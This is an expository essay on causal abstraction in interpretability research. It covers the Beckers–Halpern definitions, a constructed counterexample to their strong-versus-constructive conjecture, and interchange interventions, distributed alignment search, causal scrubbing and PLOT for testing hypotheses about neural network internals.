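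Total cholesterol can still qualify as part of an exact transformation if the only allowed low-level interventions set LDL and HDL together. The definition then allows an $\omega$ that translates diet A as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 100" and diet B as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 0". The two routes agree, but only because the high-level interventions set the risk directly. The resulting high-level model contains no intervention on the total alone, so it cannot predict what raising the total would do.

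### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern found that the original definition was too permissive in several ways. One of their examples relies on the same freedom in choosing $\omega$. In the first model, $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and in the second, the two variables are unconnected. If we may only set $X_1$ in the first model, and may only set both variables to the same value in the second, we can translate each kind of intervention into the other. The two routes always give the same result in both directions, so each model counts as an abstraction of the other, even though only the first contains a causal link.

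A high-level model can also count as exact only because of the probabilities chosen. Suppose an alarm sounds when there is smoke and its battery is charged, and a high-level model leaves out the battery. If the battery is charged with probability 1, the high-level model is an exact transformation, because the cases it gets wrong never occur. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a *uniform transformation*, which must remain exact whatever probabilities we assign to the *contexts*, meaning the settings of the factors outside the model. This is equivalent to requiring a third map, $\tau_U$, that matches each low-level context with a high-level one so that the two routes agree in every case.

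Beckers and Halpern also describe an extreme example, in which two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. The only intervention allowed is doing nothing, each model has only one context with nonzero probability, and $\tau$ sends every state of one model to the single state that occurs in the other. This pair passes the uniform condition, contrary to what Beckers and Halpern write, because a map that sends every state to the same place gives the same result whatever the probabilities are. A further requirement does exclude the pair, namely that $\tau$ be *surjective*, meaning that every high-level state must summarise at least one low-level state. They introduce this requirement for a different reason, to prevent a high-level model from including extra variables with no low-level counterpart and so being more detailed than the system it is supposed to simplify.

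Their main repair is to remove the freedom in choosing $\omega$. Any low-level intervention fixes some variables and leaves the others open, so it is compatible with a certain set of low-level states. We apply $\tau$ to every state in the set. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, then the translation is the intervention that sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation. If $S_L(x)$ is the set of low-level states compatible with the intervention $x$, and $S_H(y)$ is the corresponding high-level set for $y$, the rule is

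$$\omega_\tau(x) = y \quad \text{when} \quad \tau\big(S_L(x)\big) = S_H(y)$$

A high-level model that satisfies the uniform condition with this $\omega_\tau$, and with surjective maps for both states and contexts, is a *$\tau$-abstraction*. The rule closes the cholesterol loophole. Diet A fixes LDL and HDL but not the risk variable, so its summarised states are all those with a total of 200, whatever the risk. It can therefore only translate as "set the total to 200". Diet B has the same translation but a different outcome, so the model that uses total cholesterol is not a $\tau$-abstraction. The rule also gives the right answer for the voters. Setting all 33 votes in a group translates as setting the group's total, but setting voter 3 to "yes" only rules out a total of zero, so it has no translation.

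A $\tau$-abstraction may still cover only a few hand-picked interventions. In a *strong* abstraction, every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart, and the two routes must agree for every low-level intervention that has a translation. Some useful summaries are not strong abstractions. Beckers and Halpern consider an object with a velocity, a height and a mass, and a high-level model that describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone translates as doing nothing, because with a suitable velocity and height an object of any mass could have any pair of energies. But doubling the mass of an actual object doubles both energies. The summary works if we always set velocity, height and mass together, so it is a $\tau$-abstraction but not a strong one.

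In another example, the high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half of a 100 by 100 image and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can't differ by more than 2,500. Setting one count can therefore restrict the other, so the model again falls short of a strong abstraction. A single count of the black pixels in the upper and left halves combined would be a strong abstraction.

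The strictest definition is *constructive* abstraction. It requires a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own block of low-level variables. We divide the low-level variables into non-overlapping blocks, discard one block if we like, and compute each high-level variable from its own block:

$$\tau(Z_1, \dots, Z_n, Z_{\text{discarded}}) = \big(\tau_1(Z_1), \dots, \tau_n(Z_n)\big)$$

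The voting example fits this pattern once we allow interventions on whole groups. Each group's total comes from its own 33 votes, and the overall count determines whether the proposition passes. The energy example does not fit the pattern, because both energies depend on mass.

Geiger and colleagues show that any such division into blocks amounts to three operations: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and then merging values that we don't need to distinguish. Merging values can make an explanation better as well as shorter. If a bird pecks at any red target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Merging all the shades of red into one value removes that suggestion.

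Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the version people would use most in practice, and a lot of later work starts from it. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) calls it particularly well behaved, and also defines a linear version of abstraction, in which the map between levels is a matrix. Total cholesterol and the difference between LDL and HDL are both linear summaries, so a map can be linear without being correct.

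### When the two routes nearly agree

Exact abstractions are rare outside mathematics and computing. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a climate model that Krzysztof Chalupka and others built from wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across a grid in the equatorial Pacific. The high-level model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The high-level model is informative, but its predictions about the effect of the wind are only approximately right.

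Beckers and colleagues measure how wrong a high-level model is by applying a distance between high-level states to the outcomes of the two routes. The simplest measure takes the largest distance over all allowed low-level interventions and all contexts. If this worst-case distance is at most $\alpha$, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error $\alpha$, and an error of zero matches the exact definition. The researcher chooses the distance and can give a weight of zero to any variable they don't care about.

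If diets A and B are the only allowed ways to set total cholesterol to 200, the best single prediction of risk is 50, which is wrong by 50 for both diets. If every split between LDL and HDL is allowed, the risk can be anything from 200 (all LDL) to $-200$ (all HDL), and the best prediction is 0, which can be wrong by as much as 200.

The worst case is often too pessimistic, because we usually know something about how people will carry out a high-level intervention. A heater with a fan is likely to warm a room fairly evenly, so the freakish ways of reaching a given average temperature barely matter. Beckers and colleagues represent this knowledge with an *intervention distribution*, $\Pr(x \mid y)$, the probability that someone who makes the high-level intervention $y$ does so through the low-level intervention $x$. The error then becomes

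$$\max_{y} \sum_{x} \Pr(x \mid y)\; d\big(\tau(M_L(x)),\, M_H(y)\big)$$

where $M_L(x)$ and $M_H(y)$ are the states that result from the interventions at each level. (The full definition also averages over contexts, and matches the contexts at the two levels in the most favourable way.) This measure averages over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, but still takes the worst case over the high-level interventions themselves.

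Suppose that 90% of the people whose total is set to 200 follow diet A and 10% follow diet B. A model that predicts a risk of 100 is right for the first group and wrong by 100 for the second, so its average error is 10. In a trial with the proportions reversed, a model that predicts a risk of 0 also has an average error of 10. Each model is a fairly good approximate abstraction for its own trial, but the two contradict each other, and applying either model to the other trial raises its average error to 90. Competent researchers could reach opposite conclusions about total cholesterol in one way like this. An average error is therefore meaningful only alongside the distribution of interventions used to calculate it.

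Approximations can enter at either level. The ideal gas law, for example, first treats particles as if they collide without friction, which is an approximation at the low level, and then replaces their kinetic energies with a temperature, which is an abstraction. Beckers and colleagues prove that a high-level model within $\alpha$ of an exact abstraction is an approximate abstraction with error at most $\alpha$. Summarising can enlarge an error at the low level, because two states that are close together in the detailed description may be far apart in the summary. The bound must then be multiplied by a factor that measures how much $\tau$ can stretch such differences. Beckers and colleagues also show that some approximate abstractions can't be broken down into an exact abstraction and a separate approximation.

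A later version of the error measure, by Geiger and colleagues, is more flexible. The researcher chooses a way of comparing high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average or the maximum. In one of their examples, a model rounds whole numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. Its answer is 10 less than the true sum rounded down whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5 and the maximum is 10. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score in experiments on neural networks, is a special case of this measure. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) measures both a summary's consistency and the information it loses. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a high-level model with a single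 state is perfectly consistent with everything but contains no information.

### Wentworth's review and an unproved conjecture

By definition, every constructive abstraction is strong. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps given a few minor, unspecified technical conditions. If they were right, any summary that supports every high-level intervention would have to be built from separate blocks of low-level variables.

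Wentworth reviewed their paper in a 2020 post called *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. He thought the conjecture was probably false, because constructive abstraction can't handle a change of *ontology*, meaning a change in what the basic variables describe. His example was a fluid made of many colliding particles. We can describe it by the position and momentum of each particle or, equivalently in his view, by the density of mass and momentum at each location. The usual high-level equations for fluids fit the second description, because its variables can be grouped into fixed blocks, one for each region of space. They don't fit the first, because particles move between regions, so no fixed block of particles corresponds to a region.

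A reader working with Frederick Eberhardt, who co-wrote the paper on approximate abstraction, asked to see the full counterexample. The reader had also thought the conjecture obviously false, but every counterexample they had tried either was not a strong abstraction or contained causal loops. Wentworth then withdrew the fluid example because it was not a $\tau$-abstraction, and concluded that $\tau$-abstraction applied much less widely than he had thought.

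A simplified version of the fluid shows one obstacle to strong abstraction. Suppose the high-level variables are the numbers of particles in each region of a box. To set the number in one region without fixing the others, we would have to fix the positions of some particles and leave the rest free. But any free particle might be in that region, which would change the number. Fixing every particle sets the numbers in all the regions at once. No low-level intervention corresponds to setting the number in a single region, so the summary cannot be strong.

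In the same comment, Wentworth proposed a second counterexample. The low-level model computes some variables, shuffles them into an order that is itself a variable, and then computes a function of each. The high-level model is the same but without the shuffling. He was fairly sure that this was a strong abstraction, and that $\tau$ was not constructive, because every unshuffled variable depends on the order. He doubted that some other $\tau$ would make the high-level model constructive, but could not rule it out.

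A version with two wires is small enough to check by hand. It has inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a switch $S$, each 0 or 1. When $S$ is 0, wire $Y_1$ copies $X_1$ and wire $Y_2$ copies $X_2$. When $S$ is 1, the wires swap inputs. The high-level model has the same inputs but no switch, and its outputs $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ copy $X_1$ and $X_2$. The map $\tau$ uses the switch to find the right wire, so $Z_1$ is $Y_1$ when $S$ is 0 and $Y_2$ when $S$ is 1.

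To set $Z_1$ to 1, we can set $S$ to 0 and $Y_1$ to 1. This leaves $Z_2$ equal to $X_2$, as the high-level model predicts. Every other high-level intervention has a similar low-level counterpart. Setting only the switch translates as doing nothing, and it leaves $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ unchanged. Setting one wire without the switch has no translation, because we don't know which output we are changing. The two routes give the same result for every intervention that has a translation, so the abstraction is strong. But $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ both depend on the switch and both wires, so this $\tau$ does not divide the low-level variables into blocks.

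No other $\tau$ does better. The high-level model has two inputs and two outputs, so it needs four separate blocks from five low-level variables. Only the wires depend on other low-level variables, so each output's block must contain one wire, and each input's block must contain at least one of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $S$. That leaves at most one variable to spare, so at least one output's block contains only a wire. One input's block would then have to determine that wire's value. But the value depends on $X_1$, $X_2$ and $S$, and one block can't contain all three, because the other input's block must contain at least one of them.

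The conjecture is therefore false unless the unspecified technical conditions exclude cases like this one. Whether some natural condition excludes them is still open, and the conjecture seems to have no published proof or refutation. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate the conjecture in a framework based on category theory and note that their results do not yet settle it.

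Real computers routinely work like the two-wire example. A program can store the same quantity at different memory addresses on different runs and keep a record of where it is. A description in terms of the program's quantities then correctly summarises the machine, even though none of them corresponds to a fixed block of memory.

### Changing a rule instead of replacing it

Neural networks present a similar problem. Researchers think a network usually represents a concept as a pattern across many units, and the patterns for different concepts overlap. If two concepts share units, they can't each have their own block. Ordinary interventions don't help, because setting a unit to a fixed value disturbs every concept the unit helps to represent.

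Geiger and colleagues respond by widening the notion of an intervention. An ordinary intervention, which they call *hard*, replaces a variable's rule with a constant. A *soft* intervention replaces it with some other rule. Their new operation, the *interventional*, takes the old rule and returns a new one that can depend on it. Suppose a variable's rule computes a three-digit number, and we want to set the tens digit to 9 and leave the other digits alone. An output of 347 should become 397, and 512 should become 592. No constant can do this, because the new rule has to run the old one and then edit its output.

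The same idea works for patterns across several units. In one of their examples, two units store two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

When both bits are 1, the units are 1.28 and 0.60. To change $x_1$ to 0 without changing $x_2$, we have to set the units to 0.34 and 0.94. If $x_2$ were 0, we would have to set both units to 0. The correct new values depend on the old ones, so an intervention on $x_1$ has to transform the units' rules. We rotate the units' values back by 20 degrees, set the first coordinate, and rotate them forward again.

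Interventionals in general are too flexible to count as setting a variable, because one could turn a network into any other network with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out families of interventionals that behave like hard interventions in two respects. If two of them have different targets, we can apply them in either order with the same result, and if they have the same target, the later one completely overrides the earlier one. Setting digits meets both conditions, but flipping a bit fails the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value. We can treat the members of a family that meets both conditions as ordinary interventions on a new set of variables, such as the digits of a number or the rotated coordinates.

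This leads to a more general way of building an abstraction, in which we first rewrite the low-level model in new variables, using a map that loses no information, and then look for blocks among those variables. In the example of the two wires, we can rewrite $S$, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ as $S$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ without losing information, because the switch records which wire is which. Each high-level variable then has its own block, and we can discard the switch.

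In causal abstraction, researchers can mix the original variables to find a high-level variable that no group of individual units represents. The theory of natural latents allows this less freely, because mixing the observables can eliminate a natural latent, as it did for the two particles. When researchers mix variables in causal abstraction, the choice of mixture becomes part of the hypothesis. To claim that a network computes some high-level variable, a researcher has to specify which combinations of its activations are supposed to carry that variable, and then intervene on those combinations to see whether the network's output changes as the high-level model predicts.

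## Interchange interventions: testing a causal abstraction in a neural network

The definitions of causal abstraction assume a map $\tau$ from the network's activations to the values of the high-level variables, but nobody has that map in advance for a trained network. A researcher can set a unit's activation to 3.7 without knowing which high-level value, if any, 3.7 stands for. An *interchange intervention* avoids this problem by using an activation the network itself produced. The researcher runs the network on one input, records the activation at some location, and puts it into the same location during a run on a different input.

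*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses interchange interventions as the basis of a general method for testing hypotheses. Many papers call these interventions activation patching, though Geiger and colleagues point out that some use that name for other kinds of edit.

### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network takes three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and always outputs their sum. A person might add $a$ and $b$ first and then add $c$. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher goes through five steps:

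1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model. Here it has one intermediate variable, $S = a + b$, and the output is $S + c$.
2. Choose a *site* in the network that might correspond to $S$, such as a group of units in one layer.
3. Pick two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7).
4. Make the same swap in both models. In the causal model, $S$ takes its source value of 9 while $c$ keeps its base value of 3, so the predicted output is 12. In the network, copy the site's activation from the source run and hold it in place during the base run.
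5. Compare the two outputs.

If the site holds $a + b$, the network outputs 12. If it holds $b + c$, the swap inserts $5 + 7 = 12$, the network adds the base value of $a$, and the output is 13. The hypothesis then fails at this site, although it may still hold at another.

The choice of inputs matters. The original version of this example, in the 2021 paper, uses (4, 5, 6) as the source. A site that holds $b + c$ would then give $1 + 5 + 6 = 12$, which is also what the hypothesis predicts. The same coincidence happens whenever $a$ and $c$ change by equal amounts between base and source. One pair of inputs can refute a hypothesis but can't confirm it, so researchers test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share on which the two outputs match:

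$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(u,v)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow L(v)}(u) = H_{S \leftarrow S(v)}(u)\,\big]$$

$P$ is the set of pairs of a base input $u$ and a source input $v$. $N_{L \leftarrow L(v)}(u)$ is the network's output on the base when the site $L$ has its source value, and $H_{S \leftarrow S(v)}(u)$ is the causal model's prediction. If base and source are always the same input, this reduces to ordinary accuracy.

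With three digits there are a million pairs, and we can work out the accuracy exactly for sites with different contents:

| What the site holds | Output for base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7) | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 100% |
| $a$ and $b$, stored separately | 12 | 100% |
| $b + c$ | 13 | 6.7% |
| $a$ | 9 | 10% |
| $a + b + c$ | 16 | 10% |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6.7% |

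A site that stores $a$ and $b$ separately gets a perfect score because the swap moves both numbers together. Causal abstraction allows this, since a map that adds the two stored numbers is a legitimate $\tau$. So a perfect score doesn't establish that the network has already added the numbers by that point. To find out, the researcher has to check whether they can swap $a$ within the site without changing $b$.

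The choice of site and the two models determine $\tau$, so the researcher never writes it down. As Geiger and colleagues explain, $\tau$ maps each activation to the value the high-level variable has on the input that produced that activation. If two inputs produce the same activation but different high-level values, no such map exists and the hypothesis is false. The map assigns no value to activations that no input produces, and the test never puts them into the site.

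### Variables spread across many neurons

In early work, researchers chose candidate sites by hand and tried them one by one. Each site was a set of whole neurons, so the method could only work if different variables occupied different neurons.

Many neurons seem to have several unrelated roles. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several papers challenged this view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A companion paper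 by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons have short, predictive descriptions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

But even if every neuron has only one job, a concept may still need many neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to process each token (a word or part of a word), but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A test limited to a few whole neurons at a time is therefore likely to miss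 a lot.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how such a test goes wrong in a tiny network. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden units mix the inputs, much like the rotated bits in the previous section:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

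The output is "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. Suppose we guess that $h_1$ corresponds to the first input, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Changing the first input to 1 should make the output "true". But $h_1$ is 0.60 on the source and $h_2$ is 0.94 on the base, so their sum is only 1.54 and the output is "false". If we instead rotate both activations back by 20 degrees, replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, and rotate forward again, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the output is "true".

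Of the 16 possible pairs of inputs, this is the only one on which the wrong guess fails, so the guess has an accuracy of 94%. An accuracy figure means little unless we know what a site with no effect on the output would score on the same task. Here such a site would score 75%, because the right answer is usually "false" whatever we swap, compared with 6.7% in the three-digit example.

### Distributed alignment search

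Nobody tells the researcher which rotation to use in a real network. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns it. Let $h(u)$ and $h(v)$ be a layer's activations on the base and the source, and let $R$ be a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which may also reflect). Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rotated coordinate assigned to the high-level variable and a 0 for every other coordinate. The intervention replaces the layer's activations with

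$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h(u) + D\,R\,h(v)\big]$$

This is the same rotating, swapping and rotating back as in the tiny network. The search then looks for the rotation that minimises

$$\sum_{(u,v)} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{h \leftarrow h'}(u),\; H_{S \leftarrow S(v)}(u)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the answer that the causal model predicts. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ in small steps to reduce the total. The network's weights stay frozen throughout, and so does the causal model, so the search can only change the proposed alignment between them.

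When there are several high-level variables, each gets its own set of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version in which the remaining coordinates capture activity that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. The researcher still has to choose a layer and, in the original method, the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the number of coordinates.

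Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks they had trained to do the same task as the logic circuit from the first section, which compares two pairs of objects. They hypothesized that the networks, like the circuit, first work out whether the objects in each pair are equal. In the first layer of a 16-unit-wide network, DAS found an alignment with 100% accuracy. The best alignment from a search over groups of whole neurons reached 60%, and the whole-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. By the third layer, DAS did no better than chance, which is 50%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three runs and was measured on the same input pairs DAS used to learn the rotation.

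They then checked the learned sites for the kind of separate storage that the three-digit example can't rule out. They used a second rotation to look for the identity of the first object within the coordinates for "the first pair is equal". It scored 51%, so the network does seem to compute equality at that point instead of carrying the objects forward. In a language model, by contrast, coordinates that appeared to encode whether one word implies another actually stored the two words separately.

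DAS searches such a large space that it might be able to find an alignment in any network. It did no better than chance on small untrained networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, an early sign of spurious alignments.

### What matching outputs leaves unchecked

A causal abstraction has to match the network at every high-level variable, but an interchange intervention checks only the final output, because comparing intermediate values would require an explicit $\tau$. Suppose the adding network holds $a + b$ at one site and $c$ at another, and also has a unit that is always zero. Someone proposes a causal model that is correct except for an extra variable, $a \times b$, which they assign to the zero unit and which nothing later uses. Swapping the product never changes the model's output, and swapping the zero unit never changes the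 network's, so the accuracy is 100%. But the model is not a causal abstraction of the network, because no map can turn a constant zero into 2 when the first two digits are 1 and 2, and into 20 when they are 4 and 5.

A preference for simple hypotheses would rule out this variable, but it is less clear whether it would rule out every invented mechanism that doesn't affect the output.

Researchers interpret a perfect score differently. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models. The idle unit shows that this holds at most for effects on the output, and only if the researcher has tested every combination of swaps. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) is more cautious, saying that high accuracy supports a proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not by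 itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

Testing combinations matters because networks can contain backups. Suppose three units each hold a copy of the same bit, and the output is the majority value. The hypothesis that none of these units matters will pass every test that swaps one unit, because the other two outvote the swapped one, but it will fail when we swap two together. Early versions of the method swapped only one high-level variable at a time and could miss errors like this.

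Two other methods resemble interchange interventions but accept and reject different hypotheses. *Causal scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes only swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. If a site supposedly holds $a + b$, we can replace its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (0, 3, 7), because $a + b$ is 3 in both cases, and the output should stay at 6. The method also replaces any activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with one from a random input. It makes these replacements throughout the network and treats each path from input to output separately, so it can combine activations from more inputs than an ordinary interchange intervention can. Geiger and colleagues note that it uses the causal model only to choose the swaps and never intervenes on the model itself.

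Erik Jenner proposed *locally consistent abstractions*, which we can check one step of the computation at a time. For each variable, we can run the network's next step and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then apply the causal model's rule. The two results should match at that step, so we don't need to trace the effect through to the output. This requires an explicit $\tau$ for every variable, which the researcher can learn from data.

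The idle unit also passes causal scrubbing, since changing its value doesn't affect the output. It fails the local test because no $\tau$ can recover the product from a constant.

Duplicate mechanisms produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the network computes $a + b$ twice, averages the two copies and adds $c$, while the hypothesis mentions only the first copy. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), swapping the first copy makes the network average 9 and 3. It outputs $6 + 3 = 9$ instead of the predicted 12, so the hypothesis fails. Causal scrubbing also rejects it, because it replaces the second copy with an activation from a random input. But the local test accepts it if all the activations come from ordinary runs, in which the two copies always agree.

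Causal scrubbing has its own weakness, because more detailed hypotheses allow fewer swaps. The earlier network holds $a + b$ at one site and $c$ at another. Someone might claim instead that both sites hold all three digits, and that the output takes $a$ from the first site and $b$ and $c$ from the second. Causal scrubbing would then allow swaps only between inputs with the same three digits. These swaps change nothing, so the claim passes. An interchange intervention on the first site exposes the error, because under this claim the output should be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$, but the network outputs 12. The local test also rejects the claim, since nobody can recover three digits from $a + b$.

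| Hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idle unit computes $a \times b$ | passes | passes | fails |
| Only one of two copies of $a + b$ exists | fails | fails | passes |
| Both sites hold all three digits | fails | passes | fails |

All three fail the standard of full causal abstraction. Whether that makes it the best standard depends on what the explanation is for. Anyone editing the network needs to know about both copies of $a + b$, because an edit to just one will only partly work. One copy is enough to predict the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs, since the copies always match there.

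The methods also measure the size of an error differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the high-level model does the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is nearly right, so the total error on the local test is small. But a double pendulum is chaotic, so rounding errors grow exponentially, and after enough steps the two outputs are unrelated. Interchange intervention accuracy would be close to zero, even though most people would consider the high-level model an excellent description.

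### Finding sites with optimal transport

Learning a rotation for one layer is manageable, but a large model has many layers, and the researcher rarely knows which one to try. PLOT compares all the candidate sites before learning any rotation. It records how the output changes when each high-level variable is swapped, then does the same for each site in the network. In the three-digit example, replacing the value of $a + b$ for (1, 2, 3) with its value for (4, 5, 7) raises the output by 6, while doing the same with $b + c$ raises it by 7. The changes over many pairs form a signature, and a site that holds $a + b$ should have nearly the same signature as $S$.

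To match the two sets of signatures, PLOT uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. Each high-level variable starts with an equal amount of weight, and the more a variable's signature differs from a site's, the greater the distance between them. The solution gives each variable a list of weighted sites. PLOT then uses a second set of pairs to choose how many of these sites to use and how strongly to intervene on them, and a third set to measure accuracy. In a large network, PLOT can choose a layer first and then repeat the matching inside that layer. The researcher can use the resulting sites directly or run DAS in the chosen layer.

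Chang and colleagues compared these options on three tasks, namely the equality task, the addition of two four-bit numbers, and multiple-choice questions for a language model with about two billion weights. The best results were:

| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | DAS on every layer or time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 99.3%, 4 seconds | not tested | 99.7%, 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | 93.6%, 20 seconds | 99.1%, 15 seconds | 99.1%, 55 seconds |
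| Multiple choice | 86.1%, 68 minutes | 87.5%, 25 minutes | 89.6%, 510 minutes |

Using PLOT to guide DAS takes much less compute and is almost as accurate. The small loss of accuracy on the multiple-choice task comes almost entirely from one variable, the position of the correct answer in the list, where accuracy falls from 92% to 88%. For the other variable, the letter that labels the answer, the two methods are about equally accurate.

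The equality result is surprising because PLOT reached 99.3% using the original neurons with no rotation, while the earlier search over whole neurons reached only 60%. The networks and test pairs were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the earlier search considered only blocks of adjacent neurons, while PLOT can pick any combination, which suggests that the earlier score was low partly because the search missed better combinations. PLOT also has more freedom in how it intervenes, because it moves each chosen neuron from its base value towards its source value by an adjustable amount, which can fall short of the source value or overshoot it. An intervention that overshoots is no longer a pure swap, and it may put a neuron into a state that no input produces.

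### How many swaps are enough

Researchers can test every swap only in toy networks. A hand-built equality network with three possible shapes has only 81 inputs, but there are 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each of the two intermediate variables. In larger networks, the reported accuracy is always an estimate from a sample of swaps.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds statistical guarantees to such estimates. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance, a standard inequality says that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true accuracy whenever

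$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Limiting the error to 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 swaps, and limiting it to 1 point takes about 18,400. But this guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, which is a common way to run experiments. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are series of ranges that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however often the researcher checks.

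One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who bets on each swap. To show that the true accuracy is above 90%, we can have the gambler gain 5% of their money if the outputs match and lose 45% if they don't. If the accuracy is exactly 90%, the bet is fair, since $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$. A gambler who makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 times the starting money, and the chance is no higher if the accuracy is below 90%. So if the money reaches that level, we can reject an accuracy of 90% or less with 95% confidence. A run of 62 matches is enough, because $1.05^{62}$ is about 20.6. The actual method adjusts the size of the bets as results come in.

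Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing it with simplified versions that keep only some of the 512 units in one layer. For a version that kept the 256 units whose activations varied most, the betting method needed 64 swaps to certify an accuracy above 90%, while a more conservative confidence sequence needed 1,141.

Another problem with searching over many candidates is that the best one may have scored highest by luck. A researcher who tests 26 layers and reports the highest score can correct for this by allowing each layer only a 26th of the total chance of error. Testing the chosen site on fresh data, as in PLOT, also removes the bias. Asiaee's framework also lets the researcher concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail and then reweight the results, so that the estimate still applies to the original mix of swaps. This is better for finding failures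 than for certifying success, and on the digit network it raised the number of swaps needed from 64 to 131.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate, and the choice can matter more than the sample size. The simplified digit network matched the original 99% of the time when each of the 256 units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. At the 50% chance, none of the simplified networks in the experiment could be certified at 90%.

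## Information a system contains versus information it uses

An interchange intervention shows whether a network relies on the contents of a site. Mediation and redundancy are properties of a probability distribution, so they don't depend on what the network does with the variables afterwards. The two frameworks can therefore disagree about the same variable. Three invented systems with a few bits each show how.

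### Three small systems

Many staircases have one lamp and two switches, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. Let $a$ and $b$ be the positions of the switches, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let $V = a \text{ XOR } b$, which is 1 when the positions differ and the circuit is closed, and 0 otherwise. The lamp lights if the circuit is closed and the power is on, so the output is $V \text{ AND } c$, where $c$ is a third fair, independent bit that is 1 when the power is on.

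Suppose a network computes $V$ at one site and then combines it with $c$. On the base input $a=0$, $b=0$, $c=1$, the lamp is off. If we swap in the site's value from a source input with $a=1$ and $b=0$, the lamp comes on, as the causal model predicts. The prediction also holds for every other pair of base and source inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, compared with 75% for a site that has no effect on the output.

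Yet $V$ fails both conditions for a natural latent over $a$ and $b$. Redundancy fails because seeing one switch gives no information about whether the circuit is closed, so $H(V \mid a)$ is 1 bit, the most it could be. Mediation fails because the switches start out independent, but anyone who knows $V$ can work out $b$ from $a$, so $I(a;b \mid V)$ is also 1 bit. The only natural latent over the two switches is a constant, since they share no information.

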